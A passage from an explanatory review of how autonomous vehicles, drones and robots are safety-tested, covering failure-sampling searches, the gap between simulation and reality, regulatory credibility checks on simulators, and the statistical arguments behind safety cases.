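A search for the worst or most likely failure tends to find the same one repeatedly, as adaptive stress testing did. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, draw random samples from the whole range of likely and costly failures instead. Their program selects a disturbance $\mathbf{x}$ with a probability proportional to

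$$p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{J(\mathbf{x})}$$

where $p$ is the nominal distribution and $J$ is the cost of the resulting run. Each extra unit of cost makes a disturbance about 2.7 times as likely to be selected. The program runs many searches in parallel from different starting points, so that they do not all settle on one failure. It then adjusts the system's design to cope with the failures it has found and searches again, because the new design may fail in different ways.

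The two MIT researchers tried this on several simulated problems:

- An electricity network with up to 57 connection points and 80 lines had to stay within its voltage and power limits when lines failed. Each line had a 5% chance of failing.
- An F-16's collision-avoidance system had to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground from a range of starting conditions.
- A team of five or ten drones had to reach a goal without losing radio contact in an uncertain wind, which the simulator described with 1,280 numbers.

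Dawson and Fan then compared the failures that each method predicted for its final design with the results of 100,000 random disturbances. On the network and the drone team, the designs from two existing methods handled every failure those methods predicted, but the random tests still produced many bad outcomes. Dawson and Fan's method predicted the worst outcomes accurately. Their discussion of this comparison does not cover the F-16.

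This is a useful warning against treating a list of fixed failures as proof of safety. But the comparison measures how bad the outcomes were, not how many distinct kinds of failure the search found. The method also requires a known nominal distribution and can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) changed the formula so that severe failures no longer dominate. It is now close to one stage of bridge sampling, and selects failures roughly in proportion to how often they would occur. In the earlier example of a drone that fails in two ways, adaptive stress testing would report only the failure caused by three moderate gusts, while a sample of failures would contain both kinds, with about 73% caused by single strong gusts.

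The researchers also tested their repairs on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. The repaired software was five times safer than the original over 20 randomly chosen conditions, although 20 trials are too few to measure that ratio precisely.

### Choosing a few expensive tests

Developers can often run thousands of cheap simulations but only a few tests on the real machine. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use results from a cheap system, the *proxy*, to choose tests for an expensive one, the *target*. To predict how badly the target will do near a scenario $\mathbf{x}$, they calculate

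$$\hat{\mu}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - \beta s_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j$$

Each $\hat{y}_i$ is a prediction from a model trained on the target tests so far, and $s_i$ is the proxy's result for the same scenario. The last term averages $k$ further proxy results from similar scenarios. If the first $n$ proxy results happen to be worse than the other $k$, the predictions are probably too pessimistic as well, so the formula lowers them. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the correction.

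With the best $\beta$, the correction reduces the variance of the prediction by a fraction $\frac{k}{n+k}\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and proxy results. The correction can therefore remove at most 25% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, and at most about 2% when it is 0.15. It does not change any systematic error in the trained model.

The program first looks for scenarios unlike those already tested, then keeps the ones in which it predicts a failure. It sorts these into groups and tests one from each. The team tried it on driving plans, a robot arm picking up a can, a four-legged robot following speed commands, and vehicle detection in images. Only the tests of the four-legged robot used a physical machine.

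The paper reports up to twice as many failures as competing methods found, but the gains were often smaller. With 170 tests of driving plans, about 32% of the new method's tests revealed a failure, compared with 21% to 23% for random selection. With 30 tests of the four-legged robot, 60% did, compared with 50% for a competing method, but that experiment had only two repetitions. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which made up about 20% of the new method's tests and none of the competing method's. Some of the robot's failures occurred because it came close to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so they partly reflect the size of the area.

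The image task shows what each part of the method contributes. "Spread" here is a measure of the distance between failing scenarios.

| Version | Tests revealing a failure | Tests revealing a severe failure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Seeking unfamiliar scenarios only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Seeking likely failures only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

A team that only counts failures would choose the version with the narrowest coverage. But spread is an imperfect measure of variety, because it compares the conditions in which failures occur, not their causes. If glare misled the drone once in light wind and once in strong wind, the two failures would count as far apart despite having the same cause.

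The proxy also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. On the driving task, where the correlation was about 0.15, removing the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 32% to 35% and lowered the spread only from 0.98 to 0.95. On the image task, where the correlation was about 0.5, removing it reduced the share from 24% to 17%.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All these methods choose from conditions already described in a list, a simulator or a scenario format. Critics object that the most dangerous condition may be one that nobody thought of. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that if there are very many rare hazards, finding enough of them may cost too much, even after a developer has fixed every known hazard.

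Suppose the invented drone has 10,000 different weaknesses, and each causes a failure once in ten million passes. Together they cause one failure in every 1,000 passes. A million test passes would reveal about 952 of the weaknesses. If engineers fixed all of these perfectly, the drone would still fail about once in 1,105 passes, a failure rate less than 10% lower than before.

Testers can at least detect this problem. *Good–Turing estimation*, a statistical method from 1953, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

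$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. In the example, about 905 weaknesses would appear once in the million passes, so the estimate is 905 in a million, which matches the failure rate that remains after the repairs. If nearly every failure is still the first of its kind, the tester has good reason to think many more kinds remain.

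*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this idea to conditions that have appeared too few times to show whether a machine-learning system handles them reliably. This seems to suit safety testing better, because one success in fog is weak evidence that the system will succeed there again.

These estimates require observations from ordinary operation, because a search for failures changes how often each kind appears. They also depend on how engineers group failures into kinds, and they do not measure how serious an unseen failure would be. Estimates based on simulator observations cannot account for anything the simulator leaves out. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break the assumptions behind failure-rate estimates. They can also break the assumptions behind the estimates discussed here.

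Another response is to narrow the ODD. If the drone's operator removes the most difficult of the four levels from each of the five conditions, the number of combinations falls from 1,024 to 243. The drone will fly less often, but each remaining combination can receive about four times as many tests. This helps only with conditions that the operator can name and measure, so the drone could still encounter a kite string caught on the power line on a calm, overcast day.

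Developers can also have the system monitor its surroundings and stop when conditions go outside the ODD. The EU rules require manufacturers to state the limits of the ODD and explain what happens as a vehicle approaches them. The response may be a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. On the drone, sensors could check wind and light against fixed limits but would not recognise the kite string.

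A monitor designed to detect anything unusual might react to it, but tests on the simulated warehouse robot showed that such monitors are far from reliable. The drone also can't make itself safe by stopping, as a car can by pulling over, because it would still be in danger beside a live wire in gusty wind. Testers therefore need to search for failures in the retreat as well.

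## Whether simulated results hold for the real machine

Nearly all the failures and failure rates described so far come from simulators, which can be wrong in two ways. The system may fail in simulation but be safe in reality (a *false alarm*), or be safe in simulation but fail in reality (a *false pass*).

False passes are more dangerous than false alarms for an authority deciding whether to approve a system. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, and they may break working software while trying to repair it. But engineers usually investigate a reported failure, so they may notice the mistake, whereas a false pass gives nobody a reason to investigate. If the simulator for the invented drone leaves out the turbulence around pylons, the drone may pass every simulated test near a pylon, and its operator may discover the problem only when a real drone hits a wire.

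### How searching and tuning exploit simulator errors

A search selects the pass with the lowest score, which may be low because the drone really would come close to the wire or because the simulator put it too close. If every pass of the hypothetical drone would really stay 4 m from the wire, and the simulated closest distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the lowest simulated distance among 10,000 passes would be about 2.8 m. The search would then report a breach of the 3 m limit even though the real drone would stay outside it on every pass.

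If engineers adjust the flight software until it passes in simulation, or keep the best-scoring of many versions, they will tend to favour versions that benefit from the simulator's errors. Tuning against a simulator therefore tends to produce false passes, whereas searching it for failures tends to produce false alarms. It seems wise to reserve some physical tests solely for the final check.

### Where the differences come from

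Sensor models and contact with the ground both caused trouble in a study of Oz, a robot made by the French company Naïo that weeds vegetable fields. *The virtual lands of Oz* describes how researchers tested the robot's software in randomly generated virtual fields and compared the results with the company's field tests. The simulator reproduced three of the five problems found in the field tests, including a fault in turning at the end of a row that had caused most of the field failures. One of the three showed up only after the researchers rewrote the check they used to judge the runs. The simulator also revealed a real problem that the field tests had missed.

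The simulator missed the other two. In the field, flaws in the camera images sometimes made the robot detect one red marker stake as two, but the simulated images were too crisp to cause this error. The real robot also skidded and stopped more than 1.5 m past the end of its field, but the simulator modelled skidding poorly. The simulator also produced two false alarms, because simplified physics made the robot speed downhill and a bug in the simulation scripts delayed its stops. For the drone, the equivalent weak points would be glare in the lens, airflow around the pylons and the swinging of the wire.

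Timing can also make simulated and real results differ. Software may run faster or slower on the simulation computer than on the robot, and its messages may arrive in a different order. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* points out that a test can pass or fail with the same inputs. A simulated run and a real run can therefore disagree even if the simulator is perfect. For example, if a drone fails on half its flights in a given wind, one simulated flight and one real flight would disagree half the time. Testers should compare failure rates over repeated runs, not single outcomes.

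Simulated people may be the hardest part of a simulation to check. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots always obeyed their first instruction after five seconds, which real pilots will not always do. Physical tests do little to check this behavior if they use a dummy that follows the same script as the simulated person.

### The same tests in a simulator and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulator with a test track in California. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

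About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases failed. The team tested seven of these cases on the track: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes well away from them. A motor-driven platform moved a pedestrian dummy across the road. In one run, the car hit the dummy after its perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Track runs |
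|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Pass | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The three safe runs in the first row are not clear evidence of a flawed simulator. One of the two failing cases was unsafe in two of its four track runs and safe in the other two, so even a perfect simulator's prediction could not have matched all four. The track equipment also added errors, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

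The table also doesn't show how large some of the errors were. In one test that the simulated car appeared to pass comfortably, it came no closer than 5.45 m, but the real car came within 2.79 m in one track run, 0.29 m from failing. In the one false pass, the closest distances were 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m on the track.

The team fed the conditions recorded in four track runs back into the simulator to separate errors in the set-up from errors in the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope. The researchers then measured the largest mismatch between the real and simulated paths, using a metric that counts a difference of one metre the same as a difference of one second. They differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations of the same case differed by about 1 to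 4. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

### How much a simulated pass is worth

A case that failed in simulation was unsafe in 62.5% of its track runs, and a case that passed was unsafe in 6.7%. It is tempting to read down the columns as well and conclude that the simulator caught five of the six unsafe runs. But the team deliberately chose many simulated failures. They account for 35% of the track runs and only 2% of the simulated cases, so the rows need weighting, as in importance sampling:

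$$P(\text{unsafe}) = 0.02 \times 0.625 + 0.98 \times 0.067 \approx 0.078$$

A case drawn at random therefore has about a 7.8% chance of being unsafe on the track, and a pass in simulation lowers that to just 6.7%. On the same weighting, the simulator catches only 16% of unsafe runs ($0.0125/0.078$), not 83%.

This probably underrates the simulator, because ten of the 15 runs in the second row used simulated passes chosen because they were close to failing. If only 1% of ordinary simulated passes were unsafe on the track, a pass would cut the risk from 2.2% to 1%, and the simulator would catch 56% of unsafe runs. There are too few runs to tell which figure is more accurate. One unsafe run in 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the unsafe rate, and even that interval assumes that repeated runs of the same case are independent.

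Showing that no more than 1% of simulated passes are unsafe would take about 300 track runs without a failure, by the rule used earlier for road testing. In this study, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. Twelve such sessions would be expensive but feasible for a vehicle manufacturer, which would learn much more about false passes from them than from rerunning simulated failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* gives an example of formal reasoning about how simulated and real outcomes align, but presents it as only a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

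### Which bugs a simulator can reproduce

The evidence is more favourable for software bugs. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed by October 2017 in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. They found that most were not hard to reproduce in simulation, contrary to what they had expected. Only 10 depended on physical hardware, 13 required several events at once, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind. Many were simple. For example, a copter that received a command to arm its motors while they were already armed could not arm them again later.

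However, 81 of the bugs appeared only in certain configurations of the software, so testing only the default settings would miss them even in a good simulator. *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, which examined bugs in academic software for outdoor robots, also found that a simple simulator could reveal most of them.

These studies cannot show how many bugs a simulator misses. Timperley and colleagues mostly judged bugs by reading their fixes, without running the faulty versions. They also studied only bugs that somebody had found and fixed, so a bug that appears only in flight and has never been traced would not be in their data. For many of the bugs they did study, it was unclear whether they were discovered in flight or in simulation.

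Counting every bug equally may also understate the importance of simulating sensors realistically. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of bug-related crashes. It also found that the projects' records understated how often sensor bugs occurred and how much harm they did.

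A capable simulator also helps only if someone runs the right test. Timperley and colleagues mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed in October 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. When investigators later recreated the conditions in simulation, the simulated lander crashed too. The gap was in test coverage, so a more accurate simulator would not have closed it.

### Simulated drone failures repeated in flight

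A recent study tested drone failures found in simulation in real flight. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested Drone Response, a system that coordinates search-and-rescue drones. Their tool, SaFUZZ, issued commands at awkward moments, such as a switch to manual pilot control during take-off. It ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours. Of these, 77 ended in failure, which the team reduced to 11 distinct failures.

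Three of the 11 were false alarms caused by mistakes in the program that judged the tests, not by the simulator. The researchers tried six of the remaining eight on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. During 18 months of normal development, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights, the system's developers had found only one of the seven failures involving changes of flight mode.

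The two failures that did not recur both involved the *geofence*, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross. In simulation, the drone ignored a pilot's command or responded late after reaching the boundary, but in the field it responded as intended.

Two false alarms in six tests is acceptable given that the other four found real faults, though six tests are too few to estimate a rate. The team flew no cases that had passed in simulation, so the study did not measure false passes, though the simulator may have produced one. It did not predict that the real drone's geofence would behave inconsistently and often trigger earlier than expected. The researchers also did not repeat on the real drone a failure that affected landing, because it could have caused a crash, or one that depended on GPS interference, because they could not easily control the interference outdoors.

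### How authorities judge a simulator

No simulator is accurate about everything, so engineers assess whether it is accurate enough for a stated purpose. They call this demonstrated fitness *credibility*. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out the assessment for fully automated vehicles in Part 4 of Annex III, which lists five properties:

- Capability is what the simulator can do, and the risks of using it.
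- Accuracy is how well it reproduces real data.
- Correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability is the training and experience that its users need.
- Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the vehicle's ODD and the assessment.

The result is an "envelope", the range of uses in which the simulator can support an approval.

The manufacturer first has to *verify* the simulator by checking the code for errors, keeping rounding and similar numerical errors small, and finding out which inputs affect the results most. It then has to *validate* the simulator by comparing it with the real world on measures such as detection rates, speeds or the moment when the vehicle starts to brake. Finally, it estimates the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, works out how this affects the results, and adds safety margins where necessary.

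In the drone example, suppose test flights show that the airflow model causes errors in the closest distance with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the model of the swinging wire causes errors of 0.2 m. If the two are independent, the combined error is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36 \text{ m}$$

With a margin of two standard deviations, a simulated pass would count only if the drone stayed at least 3.7 m from the wire. A margin can also show that a simulator is unfit for its purpose. In the track study, the real car came up to 3.9 m closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one. None of the five passing cases had cleared the limit by that much, so a margin covering this error would have disqualified all of them.

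The manufacturer records the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may run its own physical tests, but it may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise. The annex sets no numerical accuracy threshold, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it. This is sensible, because simulations of car parks and motorways require different kinds of accuracy, but a manufacturer could choose a lenient tolerance if the authority did not question it closely. The regulation does not allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they apply to the vehicle's ODD.

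A proposal at the United Nations dated 10 June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A toolchain is the set of linked programs that make up a simulation. A manufacturer may use one toolchain for braking and another for cameras, and documenting each separately could prevent the common mistake of treating good results from one as evidence for the other.

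The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published a method for qualifying simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, a report from November 2026, describes three levels of qualification:

- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process of developing it
- the way people use it

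The third level matters because a good simulator can still give misleading results if a team misuses it. For example, a team might validate the drone simulator for wind and then use it to test glare. The standard can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, the new UN rules on automated driving, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Its designers also intend its principles to apply in aviation and at sea, so a drone operator could use them. Highways News quotes a policy lead at Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, as hoping it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

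### Accurate on ordinary days, wrong on rare ones

The most serious objection to these assessments is that validation data comes mostly from ordinary operation, while failure tests search for unusual conditions. A simulator could match hundreds of drone flights in light wind and still be wrong about a strong gust beside a pylon. The EU annex requires manufacturers to validate a toolchain on enough scenarios to show that it will behave equally well in those they did not check, and ordinary flights alone can't show this.

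Agreement between simulation and reality on ordinary cases can be limited evidence that a simulation predicts real failures, as the tests in *FlightDiffusion* (2025) show. A drone attempted nine manoeuvres, including tunnel navigation and landing, 20 times each in simulation and in reality. The average success rates were 62.8% and 61.7%, which *FlightDiffusion* describes as statistically equivalent. But with 180 attempts in each setting, the data are also consistent with a true difference of about ten percentage points. Similar averages also don't show that the drone failed for the same reasons in both settings, and 180 attempts provide almost no information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights.

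Physical tests can check the simulator in the scenarios where the search found failures. They should also cover simulated passes close to those failures, since the only false pass in the track study was one of these. The tests should record more than the outcome. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), which concerns small drones, recommends checking intermediate values in real-world tests and running lower-level tests when the results are inconsistent. If the simulated drone passes at 3.8 m and the real one at 3.1 m, the outcomes agree, but the 0.7 m difference is a warning that the simulator may be inaccurate.

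Another approach starts from a real flight. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes how Surrealist, the tool that ANYbotics later adapted for its walking robot, first reproduces a recorded drone flight in simulation and then generates harder variants. Engineers can therefore check the simulator against the recorded flight. If they also fly some of the harder variants with a real drone, they can see how much a variant can differ from the original flight before the simulator becomes inaccurate.

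When a combination of conditions is too dangerous to test on the real machine, engineers can often test each condition separately. They could fly the inspection drone in strong gusts beside a rope instead of a live wire, and point its camera at a wire in low sun while the drone sits on the ground. This would check the airflow and camera models, but it would miss any failure that arises only when gusts and glare occur together. Equipment can also limit which failures are tested. Fremont and colleagues found a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, but did not test it on the track because their equipment could not easily reproduce it.

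Targeted tests also depend on someone suspecting a problem. To find false passes that nobody suspects, testers need to run a random sample of simulated passes on the real machine, in addition to any tests they select with the paired-systems method described earlier. If 25 such flights produced no failures, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 11% of simulated passes are unsafe. However, the flights could reveal large errors in distance or timing long before a collision occurred. If a condition is too dangerous to fly in and engineers cannot check the simulator for that condition by testing parts of the system, the operator has good reason to exclude the condition from the ODD.

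## From test results to a safety case

When testing ends, the developers of the hypothetical inspection drone have a list of failures, an estimated failure rate, and some evidence about coverage and the simulator. They still have to deal with the failures and then explain why the results justify releasing the drone.

### What to do with a failure

Engineers first need to know whether a failure is real, whether the system could have avoided it, and whether it happened inside the ODD. They can rerun the test, check the program that classified it as a failure and, if it is safe, try to reproduce the failure on the real machine. Running a different controller in the same conditions may show that the failure was avoidable.

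A failure can still matter if it was unavoidable or outside the ODD. If a falling branch knocks the drone into the wire, there may be nothing to repair, but leaving the event out of the failure rate would make the drone look safer than it is. A failure outside the ODD matters if the drone can encounter those conditions. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to show that a system stays safe both inside and outside its intended conditions, because it may leave those conditions without detecting the change. For example, a farm robot designed for rain but not snow may be unable to tell when sleet has become snow.

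The guidance lists design changes, limits on operation and new safety requirements for failures that need action. A developer can also add a monitor or accept the remaining risk. In the earlier example, the drone met strong wind on 1% of its passes and broke the 3 m limit on 8% of those. That makes 800 breaches per million passes, when the operator will tolerate one.

Engineers could repair the controller so that the drone backs away from the wire sooner. If this cut the failure rate of strong-wind passes from 8% to 1%, 100 breaches per million would remain.

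The operator could instead ban flights above a set wind speed. With perfect forecasts, this would remove all 800 breaches and cancel only 1% of the passes. If the forecasts missed one strong-wind pass in ten, 80 breaches per million would remain. The ban alone would meet the target only if the forecasts missed no more than one strong-wind pass in 800, which seems unrealistic for gusts.

A monitor on the drone could measure the wind and trigger a retreat, but it needs a safety margin because sensors are noisy and slow. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in steady wind below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but follows a simpler rule of flying only when the steady wind is below 12 km/h. That rule works only if gusts above 20 km/h are rare in such conditions, which wind records can show. They also warn of rapid switching when conditions hover around a limit. A drone that repeatedly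 starts and abandons its retreat beside a live wire could be in more danger than one with no monitor, so the monitor should wait until the wind drops well below the limit before letting the drone resume.

Some risk will remain after all this, such as the kite string that no sensor recognises. Hodge and colleagues point to a common principle for deciding when to stop, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers keep reducing a risk until the effort and expense of reducing it further would far outweigh the safety gained. The operator should record who accepted each remaining risk and why, so that a later reader can tell it from an oversight.

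### The argument for release

The case for releasing the drone rests on six premises:

1. The requirement captures the harm.
2. The tests covered the conditions that matter.
3. The simulator is credible for those tests.
4. The estimated failure rate is acceptable.
5. The developers dealt with the known failures and introduced no new ones.
6. The version they release is the version they tested.

If all six premises are true, there is good reason to think the drone is acceptably safe for its stated use. Premises 2, 3 and 4 depend on the coverage figures, simulator checks and weighted estimates already described. Researchers pay less attention to premises 1, 5 and 6, perhaps because they involve fewer algorithms, but these are just as necessary to the argument. If an assessor were 95% sure of each premise, and the doubts about each were independent, the assessor would be only 74% sure that all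 six were true.

### Whether the requirement captures the harm

The drone's requirement is easy to check, which is a good reason to use it, but it covers only one kind of harm. A drone could stay more than 3 m from the conductor and still fall on a walker after losing power, or back into a tree. The 3 m distance could also be wrong. It might be ample in still air but too little beside a wire that swings 2 m in a gust, if the drone needs a second to react. A drone that never takes off also meets the requirement, so the developers need to test usefulness separately.

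The gap between requirement and harm tends to grow as engineers translate a requirement for a whole machine into one for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Their method, AMLAS, starts from the hazard of driving past a stop sign and derives three requirements:

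- The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

The 95% figure is safe only if testers apply it to each sign separately. If they pool the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely, find the others in every frame, and still score about 95%.

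The 1% figure depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a detector at that limit would report a non-existent sign about once every three seconds. If the car braked only after three such reports in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, it would brake needlessly about once every nine hours. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign can cause false reports in many successive frames.

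The researchers then replace the three requirements with a single measure from machine learning, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and errors in position. The detector must score at least 0.90. They say developers must show that this threshold satisfies the original three requirements, and they warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance. This applies to their own example, since a detector that misses some signs and one that draws slightly inaccurate boxes around them could both score 0.90. Only a vehicle using the first would be likely to drive through a junction when it shouldn't.

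Paterson and colleagues describe two ways to check such a translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system whose components meet their requirements and see whether anything dangerous happens. The simulation seems especially useful if the components only just meet their requirements. For the drone, a tester could replace the perception software with a program that always misplaces the wire by the largest permitted error. If the drone then hits the wire, the permitted error is too large, however well the real software performs.

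### Repairs and retests

Suppose a search found 40 passes on which the invented drone broke its limit. Engineers change the controller and rerun those passes, and the drone stays within its limit on all of them. This check is necessary, but it gives little evidence about whether the drone is now safe.

The search tailored those gusts to the old controller. A gust at second 21 was dangerous because of where the old controller had left the drone at second 20. The new controller will have left it somewhere else, so its worst gusts may be quite different. In the ANYbotics pilot, algorithm B did only slightly worse on the tests aimed at it than on those aimed at its rival, but there is no reason to expect the difference to be that small every time.

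The repair may also be too narrow. A rule that handles wind from the left near a pylon could fix all 40 passes and do nothing about wind from the right. Some passes may also have succeeded on the rerun by luck. If each fails only half the time, about 20 of the 40 would succeed on one rerun without any repair.

A repair can also cause new failures. Suppose it removes all 800 strong-wind breaches per million passes but makes the drone drift towards a second wire in light wind on 1,000 passes per million. The 40 reruns would all succeed, but the drone would be more dangerous than before. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to repeat the analysis of hazardous failures after any design change made to address one. A fair retest includes the old failures, variations on them, a new search aimed at the repaired version, and a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

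This matters more for learned systems, because retraining can change their behaviour in situations unlike the failure that prompted it. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a robot arm on its own failures. A language model diagnosed each failure from video. The program then rebuilt the scene in simulation, trained the arm's neural network on variations of it, and returned the network to the real arm. Across four tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 90% in the conditions that had caused failures, and from 62.5% to 93.75% in ordinary conditions.

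When the researchers left the original real-world training data out of the repair, success fell by 3.75 percentage points in the failure conditions and by 8.75 points in ordinary conditions. A tester who reran only the failures would have missed most of the loss. The arm still did better than before the repair, and the larger drop amounts to seven trials out of 80, so some of it may be due to chance.

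The 90% figure is largely a retest, since the arm faced the kinds of conditions that had guided its retraining. Repeated rounds give a better idea of the failures that remain after one repair. On a bowl-stacking task, success rose from 30% to 80% after one round, then to 90% and 95% as the team found and repaired further failures. On a fruit-picking task, it reached 100% after one round and stayed there, but 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

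A repair also depends on a correct diagnosis. The language model correctly identified both the stage and the cause of the failure in 69 of 80 recordings (86%), and a second attempt corrected five more. The first-attempt figure is safer for planning, because an engineer who does not already know the answer cannot tell which diagnoses need a second attempt. The six remaining errors involved small camera shifts or lighting changes, which a human reviewer might also overlook.

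### Why some tests must stay unseen

Even a large and varied set of tests loses its value as engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team runs 20 versions of the drone's software on the same 100 tests, and each version fails in 5% of conditions, independently of the others. The version with the fewest failures will fail only about 1.4 tests on average, so its failure rate will appear to be about 1.4% when it is actually 5%, the same as the others.

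AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers train and adjust the model on *development data* and compare candidates on *internal test data*. They have no access to the *verification data* until they consider a model fit for release, and people independent of the development team collect and manage it. This set should contain a higher proportion of difficult but realistic cases than the model would meet in service, so the score on it is not an estimate of performance in service.

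If the model fails on the verification data and the developers study the failures, those cases become development data, and the next version needs new verification cases. A simulator can produce new gusts from a new random seed, but engineers can also adapt a drone to the program that generates the gusts. It would therefore be better to hold back some whole conditions from development too, such as one type of pylon or the wind records from one site.

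### Whether evidence survives a software update

A version includes the code, the settings, any trained neural networks and hardware such as the camera, because changing any of these can change the drone's behaviour. Many of the ArduPilot bugs described earlier depended on the configuration. Developers can record a *hash* of the tested files, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the files, and compare it with the hash of the released files. This makes premise 6 easy to check on release day, though the premise becomes harder to maintain with every update.

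*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that reliability testing supports a claim only about the version tested. It concludes that every version needs some road testing, even if earlier versions show a trend such as a steady fall in how often safety drivers have to take over, because a single update can go against the trend.

A strict rule that discards earlier test evidence after any software change would make developers start again even after correcting a spelling mistake in a log file. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have developed for autonomous vehicles, lets assessors count earlier evidence without assuming too much. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable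 prior that fits them.

In a simple case, the assessor is a fraction $\theta$ sure before testing that the failure rate is at most some small value $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value $p$. The least favourable prior puts the fraction $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $p$. After $n$ passes without a failure, the assessor can be at least this sure of the claim:

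$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}$$

If the drone's assessor is already 90% sure that the breach rate is at most one in ten million passes, about 830,000 passes without a breach would make the assessor 95% sure that it is at most one in a million. The simple rule used for road testing would require three million, although its "95% confidence" has a different meaning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. The assessor then needs to support the 90% figure with design reviews or experience with similar drones.

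An old version's record of safe operation can provide part of that support. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have extended the method so that safe operation before a change can support claims about the changed vehicle, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement.

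A rough calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the old drone software's record over years of service has made the assessor 95% sure that it fails at most once in ten million passes. If the assessor is also 90% sure that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 85% sure that it meets the same figure, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to at most 15%. Putting 85% into the formula gives the middle row below.

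| How sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse | Breach-free passes needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 210,000 |
| 90% | about 1.3 million |
| 60% | about 3.1 million |

At 60%, the old evidence saves no testing compared with the simple rule. An assessor might reasonably be 99% sure about a corrected log message. For a retrained neural network, in which every internal number may have changed, it is hard to see what besides extensive new testing would justify 99%.

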